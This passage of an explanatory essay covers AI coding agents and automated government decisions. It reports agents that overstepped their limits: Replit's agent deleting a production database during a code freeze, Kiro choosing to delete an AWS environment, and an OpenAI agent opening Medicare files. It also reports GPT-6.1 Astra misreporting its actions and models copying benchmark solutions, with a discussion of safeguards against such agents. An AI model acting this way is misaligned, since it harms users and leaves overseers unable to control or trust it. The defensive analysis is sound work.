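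The new version still introduced 19 known regressions, or things that had worked before and no longer did. One came from a line that the agents had translated almost word for word. In Zig, an instruction placed inside a certain kind of check always runs, but Rust removes the whole check, including the instruction, from the version that users get. The feature therefore worked for developers but failed for some users. In another case, an agent left a provisional value of 64 where the original had 2,048, which cut the number of long filenames Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000, a limit that some real projects exceeded.

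Sumner's team fixed all 19, and he counts 128 older bugs that the new version removes. That is a good result for a translation of this size, but Sumner had two advantages most developers lack. The old program defined what the new one should do, and its tests were written in a third language, so they could run on both versions. He also works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025, and he used an unreleased model.

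### Why passing tests is not proof

The late fee depends on at least the due date and how many days late the payment is. With 365 due dates and 60 possible delays, there are 21,900 combinations, and the agent's two tests cover two of them. Part payments, bank holidays and refunds multiply that number. Bun's test suite makes more than a million checks and still missed 19 faults. CrowdStrike's tests, which used wildcards, also left some cases unchecked.

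Developers of coding agents rely on tests too, because most coding benchmarks count a task as solved when the agent's code passes the tests. The best-known benchmark, SWE-bench, uses real problem reports from 12 open-source projects. The model gets the report and the code as it stood before the fix, but not the tests. In 2024, OpenAI had experts remove faulty tasks, which left 500 in a version called SWE-bench Verified.

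OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks it examined from this set. At least six engineers reviewed each task. Some tests required a detail that the task description never mentioned, such as a function called "get_annotation", so correct solutions that used another name failed. Others checked for three repairs when the description mentioned only one. OpenAI chose these tasks because one of its models had often failed them, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole set, but the flawed tasks make up at least 16% of the set's 500.

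These flaws make agents look less capable than they are. OpenAI also found that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could each reproduce details of some published fixes from memory, which makes agents look more capable than they are. The models could do this because the projects are public and were in the training data.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An agent-assisted review put the figure at 27.4%, and engineers who checked the same suspect tasks put it at 34.1%. For 9.4% of the tasks, the problem the engineers cited most often was overly lenient tests, which an incomplete repair can pass. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an individual's audit of the full set, puts the share of unsolvable tasks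 at 15–24%.

The best model's pass rate on SWE-bench Pro had meanwhile risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, that model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Lenient tests could explain some of those passes, and lucky guesses a few more. In others, the model may have found the answer somewhere.

There is evidence that models look up the answers to benchmark tasks. Cursor, which sells a coding tool and its own models, studied how Anthropic's Opus 4.8 Max had solved tasks in the SWE-bench Pro benchmark. According to Hyrax (2026), a software company, Cursor found that in 63% of its successes the model had retrieved the fix from the project's history or the web. When Cursor blocked both routes, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The score would have fallen much further if the model had needed to look up all of those fixes, so it could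 apparently have solved most of those tasks on its own. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis dropped the benchmark from its rankings after finding that models copied solutions from project histories.

Looking up an old fix defeats the purpose of a test, though it is often sensible in ordinary work. An agent that works towards passing tests can also get around an employer's tests. It could make the late-fee code return the right answer for only the two tested payments, or delete a test that fails. A supplier can guard against this by keeping some tests where the agent can't read them and requiring a person to approve any change to the rest.

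Code that passes its tests without cheating may still not be good enough for the people who have to maintain it. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers, who decide what goes into their projects, reviewed 296 pull requests by AI models without being told who had written them. They also reviewed 47 human fixes that the projects had accepted years earlier and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 68%, so that a rate of 34% counted as 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI pull requests that passed the tests.

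Some changes were rejected over style or the project's conventions, and some because they broke other code or didn't solve the reported problem. METR cautions that the models had one attempt, whereas a human developer would normally revise the work after comments. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is also more than a year old. The result is better evidence about the limits of tests than about today's agents. A supplier that merged every change that passed its tests would have accepted many that its own experts would send back.

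### More changes than people can read

Review can catch what tests miss, but only if reviewers keep up with the volume of code. The company in He and colleagues' study is an example of what can happen when they can't. In June 2025, its chief technology officer asked staff to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. The researchers followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the average active developer submitted 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025.

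AI probably caused only part of that rise. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with colleagues' output in the same months, and estimated that AI had multiplied output by about 1.5. Two other methods gave average increases of only 14–18%, neither statistically significant at the usual level, though the researchers think these methods understate a gain that grows with use. Developers also chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. The company was keen on AI and paid for unlimited use, so others may gain less.

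The effect on review is easier to see. The total number of pull requests tripled, while the number of reviewers grew by half.

| | Before the target | April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests that an AI system reviewed | 19% | 84% |
| Pull requests on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that the company merged | 91% | 85% |

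The share of changes that developers later reverted, or undid, stayed about the same. Developers were also no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature soon after an AI-authored change. He and colleagues read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems right. But because the total number of changes grew, the number of reverts per developer rose about 1.4 times, so the company's customers may have met more faulty changes each month even though each change was no riskier. Counting reverts also misses faults that nobody has noticed yet.

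Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. *Comprehension Audits* found that people reviewed AI pull requests less often than other pull requests, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. Weighting the results by contributor removed the gap, so a few prolific users may account for it. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests to public projects were merged faster on average than people's, and suggests they may be smaller and more focused. At He and colleagues' company, AI-authored changes took about 20% longer from first human review to merge than other changes of similar size by the same developer.

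Much of the extra code developers produce with AI tools never reaches users. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, so that few people in the comparison group would be using AI privately. Developers who had adopted every type of tool, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, made 180% more commits but only 30% more releases.

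Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the steps that people still do. Suppose a change takes six hours to write and four hours to review and release. If an agent wrote it instantly, the team could finish only 2.5 times as many changes. The extra code may also be wordier, or belong to projects that nobody meant to release. The researchers could measure quality only indirectly, through app ratings and downloads. App stores gained new apps, but total use of new apps didn't rise.

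Code review by a colleague is an obvious step to cut for a company that wants more releases from the same staff. By the end of the period covered in He and colleagues' study, the company had begun to accept some changes with an AI review and automatic approval.

### Defects and security

In two surveys, most leaders reported problems linked to AI-written code. The debugging company Undo surveyed 300 engineering leaders at large firms, and 81% said their organisation had suffered an incident or outage linked to AI coding tools within six months (Stokel-Walker, *AI code causes real world production outages*, 2026). A vice-president of CloudBees, which sells software for managing releases, cites another survey in which 81% of leaders reported more production problems tied to AI-generated code (*The visibility gap that's smuggling risk into AI code*, TechRadar, 2026).

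Both companies sell tools for the problem they describe. An outside firm, Coleman Parkes, carried out Undo's survey for Undo, according to InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026). The question is also likely to produce a high figure. If agents write 80% of a company's code, they will have written the code behind about 80% of its failures even if their work is as good as human developers' work. A company with three unrelated incidents would then have a 99% chance of linking at least one to AI.

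A study by New Relic, which sells monitoring software, found that AI-generated code causes nearly twice as many critical problems in operation as human code that colleagues have reviewed, according to Help Net Security's *Senior engineers are spending their week cleaning up AI-generated code*. But most teams in the study said they often released AI code without checking it line by line, so the difference could come from the missing review as much as from AI having written the code. About three in ten organisations also reported new security vulnerabilities, with no figure for how many had them before.

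The findings of independent research are less dramatic. He et al. cite an earlier study of open-source projects that adopted Cursor, which found a temporary increase in development speed and a lasting increase in code complexity. Other work they cite found that developers rewrite agents' code more often, and that maintenance falls on a shrinking group of experienced reviewers. However, a controlled experiment found that developers had no more trouble extending code written with AI help than other code.

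These studies suggest that the main problem so far is code that gradually becomes harder to maintain, and they offer little support for the widespread breakdown that vendors describe. They provide less evidence about security. A vulnerability can sit in a program for years without causing a revert or a complaint, so the measures that reassured He and colleagues would not detect it. After merging the Rust version of Bun, Sumner's team ran 11 rounds of AI security review, which found problems to fix.

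### Stronger checks

Suppose the agent's late-fee code treats every month as having 30 days. It passes both tests because both use a bill due on 1 March and payments later that month. But if a bill is due on 28 February and the borrower pays on 9 March, nine days late in most years, the code counts 11 days and charges her $40.

Property-based testing would probably find this error. The developer writes a rule that should always hold, rather than a list of examples, and software tests it on thousands of random inputs. One such rule is that two borrowers who pay equally late owe the same fee, whatever the month. The software would soon try a bill due at the end of February and report that it breaks the rule.

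Bun's developers use a related method, fuzzing, which feeds a program unusual inputs to see whether it misbehaves. Since the merge, they have run 100 billion such tests on the parts of Bun that read code and data files, which led to about 15 pull requests. Neither method detects violations of a rule that nobody thought to write. If the agent counts the days to the wrong date, it does so in every month, so the two borrowers still owe the same fee and the test passes.

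Staged release limits the damage from faults that earlier checks miss. The supplier first gives the change to perhaps 1% of customers, watches for crashes or a jump in fees, and returns to the old version if something looks wrong. With a first stage of 1%, CrowdStrike's faulty file would have crashed about 85,000 machines instead of 8.5 million. Bun's new version also reached users in stages. Anthropic built it into its coding tool Claude Code in June, while Bun's own site still offered the old version as the standard download. Willison (2026), an independent developer, found an unreleased version of Bun in his copy of Claude Code.

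A staged release reveals only faults that appear while the release is being monitored. If the supplier releases the late-fee change in June, the February error won't appear for eight months. Returning to the old version also doesn't refund the fees charged in error, for which the lender or the supplier may be liable.

The strongest check is formal proof, which shows mathematically that the code meets its specification for every possible input. For the late fee, the specification could be that, for any due date and payment date, the fee is $0 if the payment comes no more than ten days after the due date and $40 otherwise. No one could prove that the code with 30-day months meets this specification, because it gets the fee wrong for the February payment. An agent can write both the code and the proof. A small, separate program then checks each step of the proof, so the lender doesn't have to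 trust the agent's reasoning.

Rust's compiler gives a limited guarantee of the same kind. It rejects code that could misuse memory in certain ways, except in sections developers mark as unsafe, which make up about 4% of Bun's new code. The compiler caught none of the 19 regressions because it checks memory safety, not whether Bun does what its users expect. Proving that would require a precise statement of everything Bun should do, and the closest thing to one was the old program's half-million lines of code.

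A full specification is feasible for a small change like the late fee, but it has to be right. Suppose the developer had written only that nobody who pays within ten days is charged. An agent could satisfy that with code that never charges anyone, and the proof would be valid. The fuller version above rules this out, but it doesn't define "payment date". If the code uses the date the bank credits the money, a borrower who pays on the ninth day, just before a long weekend, may be charged $40 even though the code has been proved to meet the specification. The reviewer's job is easier because she can read one sentence instead of several hundred lines of code, but she still has to ask the lender which date it meant.

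## Agents with access to running systems

If an agent submits the late-fee change as a pull request, the mistake can't charge anyone $40 unless a reviewer accepts the change. But if the agent can send commands to the lender's live database, a wrong command takes effect as soon as it runs. Developers call the live system "production", to distinguish it from test copies. A command sent straight to production skips the pull request, and often the automated tests and the staged release too. An engineer watching the agent may be too late to stop it, because deleting a table of payments can take less than a second.

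### An outage at Amazon and a deleted database

In February 2026, the Financial Times reported on a December 2025 outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. Its unnamed sources said that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes without supervision, and that Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The outage lasted 13 hours, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, which summarises the report. Amazon blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls" and said that any developer tool, or an engineer working by hand, could have caused the same problem. It said the outage had affected a single service, which shows customers their AWS spending, in one of its 39 regions.

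TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted the environment. The newspaper's sources also described a second outage involving an AI tool, but Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false".

The two sides are closer on permissions. In the newspaper's article, *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, employees said that the company treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer who ran them and gave the tools the same permissions as the engineer. They added that the engineers hadn't needed a second person's approval, though they normally would have. Amazon said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

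Both explanations can be true. The permissions made a deletion possible, and if the sources are right, the agent chose to delete. Narrower permissions or a second approver would probably have prevented the outage under either explanation. Amazon has since required peer review for access to production, although The Stack notes that the company didn't specify who counts as a peer.

The main facts of an earlier case are clearer. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, was building software with a coding agent from Replit. He had declared a code freeze, which meant the agent was not to change anything, but it deleted his production database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and said it was "unacceptable and should never be possible" (SFist, 2025).

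Accounts differ on whether Lemkin lost the data permanently. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an incident database entry with an AI-generated summary, mentions permanent data loss. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered the data himself after the agent had told him that a rollback (returning the database to an earlier state) wouldn't work. The agent also wrote that it had "panicked", but this is weak evidence of what went wrong, for the same reason that a model's account of why it refused a loan is weak evidence of why it did so.

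The freeze failed because it was only an instruction, and the agent could still delete data. Replit's remedies mostly changed what the agent could do. The company separated customers' development databases from their production databases, improved its rollback system and began work on a mode in which the agent can only plan. Other agents have made similar mistakes. A few days later, according to Vanlightly, an engineer, Google's Gemini CLI agent deleted the files of a user who was trying it out.

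### Agents that exceed their authority

Lemkin had given the agent access to his project, but on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files that nobody had given it access to. OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending as part of an internal test. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian agency, it opened the files on a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance system. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* reports that the agent saw aggregate statistics and internal file names, and that the portal holds no individual patients' data.

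The Australian government learned of this nearly 12 weeks later. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delay from emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 19 June | The agent opens the files |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident during a review of past runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare |
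| 11 September | Agency staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox |
| 15 September | The agency confirms that the portal has a vulnerability |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese has made the breach public |

Neither organisation noticed the breach when it happened. OpenAI then spent a month on what it called "validating and investigating the facts" before it told anyone outside the company. Albanese said that an investigation would examine why government systems had not detected the agent, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). His office did not hear about the breach until nine days after the email arrived.

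At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised and promised to notify affected organisations immediately, even with partial information. He said that OpenAI now monitored models in real time during tests, and that an alarm went off if they used the internet in unintended ways. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that this monitoring allowed OpenAI to tell the New South Wales government about another breach within 48 hours. Faster detection gives the victim more time to respond, but in that case it didn't keep the agent out. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* says that Australia plans to make reporting of AI breaches compulsory as part of a bill due in 2027.

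The incident is a poor guide to how often an agent in ordinary use would do this. The agent lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and OpenAI found the breach in a review of billions of runs. But even if only one run in 100 million ended in a breach, a billion runs would produce about ten.

On 28 September, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that, in internal tests, the model tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without checking back and sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had done. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that it sometimes turned to outside tools or services even when this could be unsafe.

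The press coverage includes no figures for how often this happened, but OpenAI considered it serious enough to give up a planned launch. The two faults are worse together because a supervisor who relies on the agent's own reports won't learn that it has exceeded its authority if the reports leave that out. An employer therefore needs limits that work even if the agent ignores its instructions and misreports what it did.

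### Safeguards for one database migration

Companies developed most of these limits for human engineers, who also delete things by mistake. Suppose the lender's software supplier discovers that its database stores only one date for each payment. To settle which date counts for the late fee, it wants to store both the date the borrower sent the money and the date the bank credited it. This kind of change to a database's structure is called a migration. An agent has to copy two million payment records into a new table that has both dates for each payment, switch the software to that table and delete the old one.

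Suppose also that the agent runs with all the permissions of the engineer who started it. She can change any table, delete backups, email borrowers and rent more servers. *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (Elsayed and Jones, 2026), which draws on interviews with ten practitioners and experts and a survey of 370 executives, reports that agents usually run under the account of the person who created them. A colleague without access to health records can therefore reach those records through an agent created by someone who has access. Elsayed and Jones work for Credo AI, which sells software for governing AI, but their description matches what Amazon employees told the Financial Times.

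The first safeguard is least privilege, which means giving each worker only the access the task requires. The agent needs to read the old payments table and write to the new one, so it gets no access to the table of loan balances. If it mistakes that table for an unused copy and tries to delete it, the database rejects the command.

The supplier should also give the agent its own credentials, the keys that identify a user to a system. One key would work only on the test copy and another only on production. If the agent tries to clear out test data but has connected to production by mistake, its test key won't work. With separate keys, the engineer can also cut off the agent without locking herself out, and investigators can more easily tell the agent's actions from hers.

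Separation of duties means dividing a risky job so that nobody can complete it alone. In a bank, for example, the employee who enters a large payment can't also release it. In the migration, the agent might run out of storage and delete old backups to make room. It couldn't delete them if a person controlled the backups through an account the agent can't use. A second agent could hold that account, but if it ran on the same model, it might make the same mistake.

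The agent should also need the engineer's approval for irreversible actions, such as deleting the old table. She must see the exact command and enough evidence to judge it. If the old table has 2,000,000 records and the new one has 1,994,000, she should refuse until someone finds the missing 6,000. Those counts should come directly from the database, since the agent's report may be wrong.

The database itself has to block the deletion until she approves. In TechTarget's article, Andrew Cornwall, an analyst at Forrester, warns that "AI guardrails are suggestions rather than hard boundaries". An agent could ignore a written instruction to ask first, just as Lemkin's agent ignored his code freeze. In Elsayed and Jones's survey, 80.2% of the executives gave a rating of critical or highly critical to automated safeguards that block agents when they break a policy.

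Backups limit the damage if a destructive command gets through. Suppose the supplier makes a backup every night at 2 a.m. and the agent damages the payment records at 3 p.m. Restoring the backup would lose the records of 13 hours of payments, or 1,300 payments at 100 an hour, and the software might charge late fees to borrowers who had paid on time. Making another backup just before the migration would avoid most of this loss. Staff should also practise restoring the data, so that they needn't rely on the agent to tell them whether it is possible.

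Rate limits reduce the damage from mistakes that build up. Suppose the agent converts 5,000 records a minute and puts the wrong date in every one. If an engineer notices after ten minutes, 50,000 records are wrong. With a limit of 200 records a minute, only 2,000 would be wrong. But the whole migration would take about a week instead of less than seven hours, so the supplier might raise the limit once someone has checked the first few thousand records.

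Limits on emails and spending work the same way. If the wrong dates trigger late-fee notices, a limit of 50 emails an hour would keep most of the notices from going out before anyone caught the error. A spending limit of $500 would stop an agent that rented a larger server each time the job failed.

Finally, someone must be able to stop the agent. It may not obey a request to stop, and commands it has already sent may still be waiting to run, so the engineer has to revoke its key, cancel those commands and stop any other agents it has started. An automatic stop would be faster, and could be triggered when, for example, the two tables no longer have the same number of records. Repeated attempts to do something the database refuses should also alert someone, since the agent may be looking for another way to do it, as the one in Australia did.

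If the agent is stopped after converting half the records and the software expects all of them in one format, payments may fail. The agent should work in small batches that the database either completes or cancels as a whole, and the software should keep using the old table until the new one is ready.

These safeguards would have helped in the real cases too. A key that worked only in development would have protected Lemkin's database, and requiring a second person's approval would have given someone a chance to reject the AWS changes. But none of these safeguards would reveal that an agent had copied the same date into both columns. The record counts would match, and the backup would be useful only once someone noticed the error.

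### How much autonomy the limits cost

One objection is that so many restrictions make an agent hardly worth using. Suppose the migration takes 40 steps, each step needs approval, and an engineer takes 15 minutes to respond to each request. The agent would spend ten hours waiting, and the engineer might have done the work herself in that time. An agent that gives up at every obstacle isn't much use either. Digital Trends reports that GPT-6.1 Astra had become better at finishing its tasks, and that OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, finds it difficult to balance this persistence against staying within scope.

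Government advice has so far favoured restricting agents. In May 2026, cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand published guidance on agentic AI, the five countries' first according to Mayer Brown's *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026). It recommends using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, according to PAI Platform's *Five Eyes Agencies Issue Joint Guidance on Careful Adoption of Agentic AI* (2026). Taken literally, this would rule out the migration and most work on loan files and benefit claims.

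The guidance also suggests a less restrictive approach. AutoKaam's *Five Eyes Guts Agentic Rollouts, Bleeds the Productivity Pitch* quotes the guidance as telling organisations to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency. If reversibility matters most, the supplier can let the agent work freely where mistakes can be undone and require approval elsewhere.

| Step in the migration | Can the supplier undo it? | Who decides |
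| --- | --- | --- |
| Try the migration on a test copy with invented borrowers | Yes, by discarding the copy | The agent |
| Copy the records into a new table | Yes, by deleting the new table | The agent, within a rate limit |
| Switch the software to the new table | Easily at first, but less so once new payments exist only there | The agent, with an engineer's approval |
| Email borrowers about corrected fees | No | The agent, with an engineer's approval |
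| Delete the old table | Only from a backup | An engineer, some weeks later |

If only these last three steps need a person, the engineer responds three times instead of 40, and the total wait falls from ten hours to 45 minutes. She is also more likely to read three requests carefully than 40. This answers most of the objection for planned work like the migration.

But someone other than the agent has to decide which actions are reversible. Replit's agent wrongly said that Lemkin couldn't recover his data, and an agent that mistook a permanent deletion for a reversible one would be more dangerous. An action can do lasting harm even if the supplier can restore the database. If a wrong fee leaves a borrower unable to pay her rent, refunding the $40 a month later doesn't undo the harm. Reading can be irreversible too. Services Australia could repair its portal, but it couldn't undo the agent's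 access to the files. An agent that only reads confidential records therefore still needs limits on what it can open and where it can send the contents.

The objection is strongest during an outage, when waiting for approval also does harm. If the lender's payment system fails at 3 a.m., borrowers can't pay until someone repairs it. The supplier could list a few reversible repairs that the agent may make without asking, such as restarting a server or returning to the previous version of the software. The list wouldn't include deleting and recreating the whole system. If none of the listed repairs worked, the agent would have to wake an engineer while the borrowers waited.

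## Deciding claims, permits and taxes for a government

Someone who claims a disability benefit can apply to only one office, whereas a borrower charged the wrong late fee can ask for a refund and take her next loan elsewhere. The benefit office also has less freedom than a lender, because legislation fixes who is entitled to the money, who may decide, and what officials must do before they refuse a claim. An agent that takes over part of the work has to work within those rules.

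### A disability claim from form to tribunal

Suppose Grace, a 45-year-old in England with rheumatoid arthritis, claims Personal Independence Payment, a benefit that helps with the extra costs of a disability or long-term illness. She fills in a form about how her condition affects activities such as cooking and washing. A health professional who works for a contractor assesses her, and an official at the Department for Work and Pensions then awards points for each activity. She gets the standard rate for daily living if she scores at least 8 points, and a higher rate if she scores at least 12.

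| Activity | What Grace needs | Points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Preparing food | Someone to help her | 4 |
| Washing | Someone to help her in and out of the bath | 3 |
| Dressing | Someone to help with the lower half of her body | 2 |
| Total | | 9 |

Grace qualifies with nine points. But if the official thinks she could cook alone with a special stool and light pans, she scores two points for cooking instead of four. Her total falls to seven and she gets nothing. The regulations count an activity as possible only if she can do it safely, to an acceptable standard, as often as she needs to and in a reasonable time. The result might therefore depend on whether someone who drops a hot pan once a fortnight can cook safely.

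If the department refuses, Grace normally has a month to ask it to reconsider. If it still refuses, she can appeal to an independent tribunal, which considers the evidence afresh and can question her in person. She can appeal further only on a point of law.

Deciding the claim involves several kinds of work. Some steps apply fixed rules, such as the age limit, and some establish facts, such as how often Grace needs help. Others require judgment on legal questions that reasonable people may answer differently. Where the office has discretion, it may lawfully choose among several outcomes.

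| Step | Kind of work | What an agent could do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Check Grace's age and residence, add up her points | Fixed rules | Little, because ordinary software does this more reliably |
| Gather her form and medical letters | Clerical work | Nearly all of it, including asking for missing pages |
| Establish how often she needs help | Fact-finding | Compare the documents, point out contradictions and draft questions |
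| Decide whether she cooks "safely" | Judgment | Propose points and cite the evidence for them |
| Decide whether to waive an overpayment | Discretion | Prepare the file for an official |

Establishing the facts is harder than it looks in the table. Grace's doctor might write that she "manages at home". An agent could take this as evidence that she cooks, although the doctor has never seen her kitchen and may have meant that her sister cooks for her. An experienced official would probably ask what the doctor meant.

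Permit and tax decisions also involve both fixed rules and judgment. Software can check whether a planned house extension exceeds a height limit, but deciding whether it takes too much light from the neighbours requires judgment. Software can also calculate the tax on a salary, but someone has to judge whether a courier who works for one company is really self-employed.

### What makes a public decision lawful

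A lender that feels sorry for Leila can bend its own rules, but a benefits official can't do this for Grace, because a government department may pay only what legislation allows. An agent that awarded her an extra point out of something like sympathy would be acting unlawfully, even if nobody complained.

The decision must also come from someone entitled to make it. In Britain, the law gives most benefit decisions to a minister, and officials make them in the minister's name. The Social Security Act 1998 also allows a computer to make them if an officer is responsible for its operation. Parliament had ordinary software in mind, and it is less clear what that responsibility involves when an agent chooses its own steps and a supplier can change the model.

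A decision-maker must consider everything relevant and nothing irrelevant. An official who never opened the letter from Grace's hospital has made a legal error, even if the letter would not have changed a reasonable person's mind. An official who counted her nationality against her has also made a legal error. An agent that receives an 80-page file may overlook a page, and its claim to have read everything is weak evidence that it did. Officials must also keep an open mind where the law gives them discretion. A department that instructs an agent never to waive an overpayment above £500 has effectively abolished a power that Parliament told it to use case by case.

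Grace is also entitled to a fair hearing. For many decisions, this means the office must tell people the case against them and let them reply before it acts. HMRC suspended child benefit first, and only then told people the case against them and let them reply. In many cases the office must also give reasons for its decision.

Finally, a court or tribunal must be able to review the result. A tribunal can decide Grace's claim again, but courts usually review decisions more narrowly. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, argues that American courts often test whether an agency's conclusion was plausible, not whether it was correct. Judges lack the expertise to redo the agency's work, so they check its record and its reasons. That check works poorly for language models, which can write plausible reasons for almost any conclusion.

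Caputo would have courts check how an agency tested its AI. Agencies would keep a file on each system's purpose, tests and versions, and judges would defer to agencies that had audited their systems properly. He also proposes counting some model updates as changes to the rule. Suppose a new model applies "safely" more strictly, and the share of claims like Grace's that succeed falls from 60% to 45%. For claimants, the effect is the same as if a minister had changed the regulations. Caputo would require the agency to go through a formal process before switching to the new model.

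The proposal would give agencies a reason to test their systems well, and one audit could cover thousands of decisions. But an audit of average performance can't show whether the agent read the letter from Grace's hospital, so she would still need an appeal on the facts of her own case.

### How legal systems treat automation

Since 2017, section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act has allowed an authority to fully automate a decision only if a law permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of judgment. A separate, more permissive provision for social benefits allows automation unless there is a reason for an official to handle the case. The office must also consider relevant facts from the claimant that the automated process would miss.

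German tax law has a safeguard like this. A tax office can issue a fully automated assessment, but an official has to deal with the return if the taxpayer writes something in its free-text field for explanations. The rule is meant to let people reach an official by explaining why their case is unusual. Governments will be tempted to drop it because an agent could read the field, but people would then lose that way of reaching an official.

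In Australia, a court had to decide whether a computer-generated letter was a decision. In 2014 the tax office wrote to a taxpayer named Pintarich that it would waive the interest on his tax debt if he paid about A$839,000 by a certain date. He paid, but the office later demanded more interest and said that the letter, which an official had produced with a template, was a mistake. In 2018, two of three Federal Court judges sided with the office. They held that a decision requires a mental process as well as an outward act, and that no official had gone through that mental process. The dissenting judge thought the law should keep up with how governments now work.

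The judgment creates a problem for agents. If only a mind can decide, a government could disown a favourable letter from an agent, and a claimant might have no decision to appeal against. Some Australian laws, including social security law, avoid this by treating a computer's output as an official's decision. The government began consulting on a general framework in late 2024. It has also amended privacy law so that, from December 2026, organisations covered by that law must describe their use of automated decisions in their privacy policies.

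Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in 2019, requires federal departments to fill in a questionnaire that places each system at one of four levels according to its effects. The levels range from slight, brief and reversible effects at level I to very serious and permanent ones at level IV. Software may decide alone at levels I and II, but a person must make the final decision at levels III and IV. Departments must also explain refusals and publish the assessment.

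Britain loosened its rules on automated decisions on 5 February 2026, when the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced its copy of the GDPR's Article 22. Hogan Lovells' *AI and Automated Decision-Making in the UK (Part I)* calls the changes the biggest departure from the EU's data rules since Brexit. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes a shift from a general prohibition to a permission with safeguards. A person must still be able to learn of the decision, contest it and get a human to intervene.

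The new permission does not fully cover benefits decisions. According to Chambers' *Key provisions of the Data Use and Access Act 2025*, the restriction still applies to significant decisions that rely even partly on special category data, including health data. The department could therefore automate a refusal of Grace's claim only under strict conditions, such as her explicit consent. An unemployment claim with no health information would have less protection.

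An April 2025 memo from the White House budget office, M-25-21, governs how US federal agencies use AI. AI counts as high-impact under the memo if its output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on someone's rights or safety. Agencies must test high-impact systems before using them, assess their impact, monitor them and offer people a way to appeal, although they can waive these duties in some cases. Caputo cites a federal inventory of 3,611 uses of AI, of which agencies classed 445 as high-impact. The memo also directs agencies to adopt AI faster, and a later administration could withdraw it without congressional approval.

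| Country | What the rule depends on | Could software alone refuse a claim like Grace's? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Germany | Whether the decision needs judgment or an official's attention | Probably not |
| Australia | Whether the particular law accepts a computer's decision | Possibly |
| Canada | How serious and lasting the effects are | Not if the system is at level III or IV |
| United Kingdom | Whether the decision uses sensitive data | Only under strict conditions |
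| United States | Whether AI is a principal basis for the decision | Possibly, with the memo's safeguards |

The German and British rules also share a weakness, which is that they restrict only decisions that software makes alone. An agency can therefore avoid them by giving an official a real part in the decision. The Canadian and American rules also cover systems that only support a decision, so it is harder for a department to avoid them by having an official click "approve".

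### Three earlier failures

Governments automated benefit decisions long before AI agents existed, sometimes with disastrous results. Australia's Robodebt scheme began with a pilot in 2015 and ended in November 2019. It compared what people on benefits had reported earning each fortnight with the annual income in their tax records. When the figures didn't match, the system often spread the annual income evenly over the year.

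Suppose a student earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no income while on benefits. Averaging would spread her A$13,000 across the whole year, as A$500 a fortnight. If each dollar above A$150 reduced the benefit by 50 cents, the system would calculate that she had been overpaid A$175 each fortnight she was on benefits, and she would get a bill for A$2,275 that she didn't owe. To have the bill cancelled, she would need to find payslips from years earlier.

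The government unlawfully demanded about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million. It agreed to refund the money and pay A$112 million in compensation, then agreed in 2025 to pay another A$475 million. A royal commission reported in 2023 that officials had known of doubts about the scheme's legality before it began.

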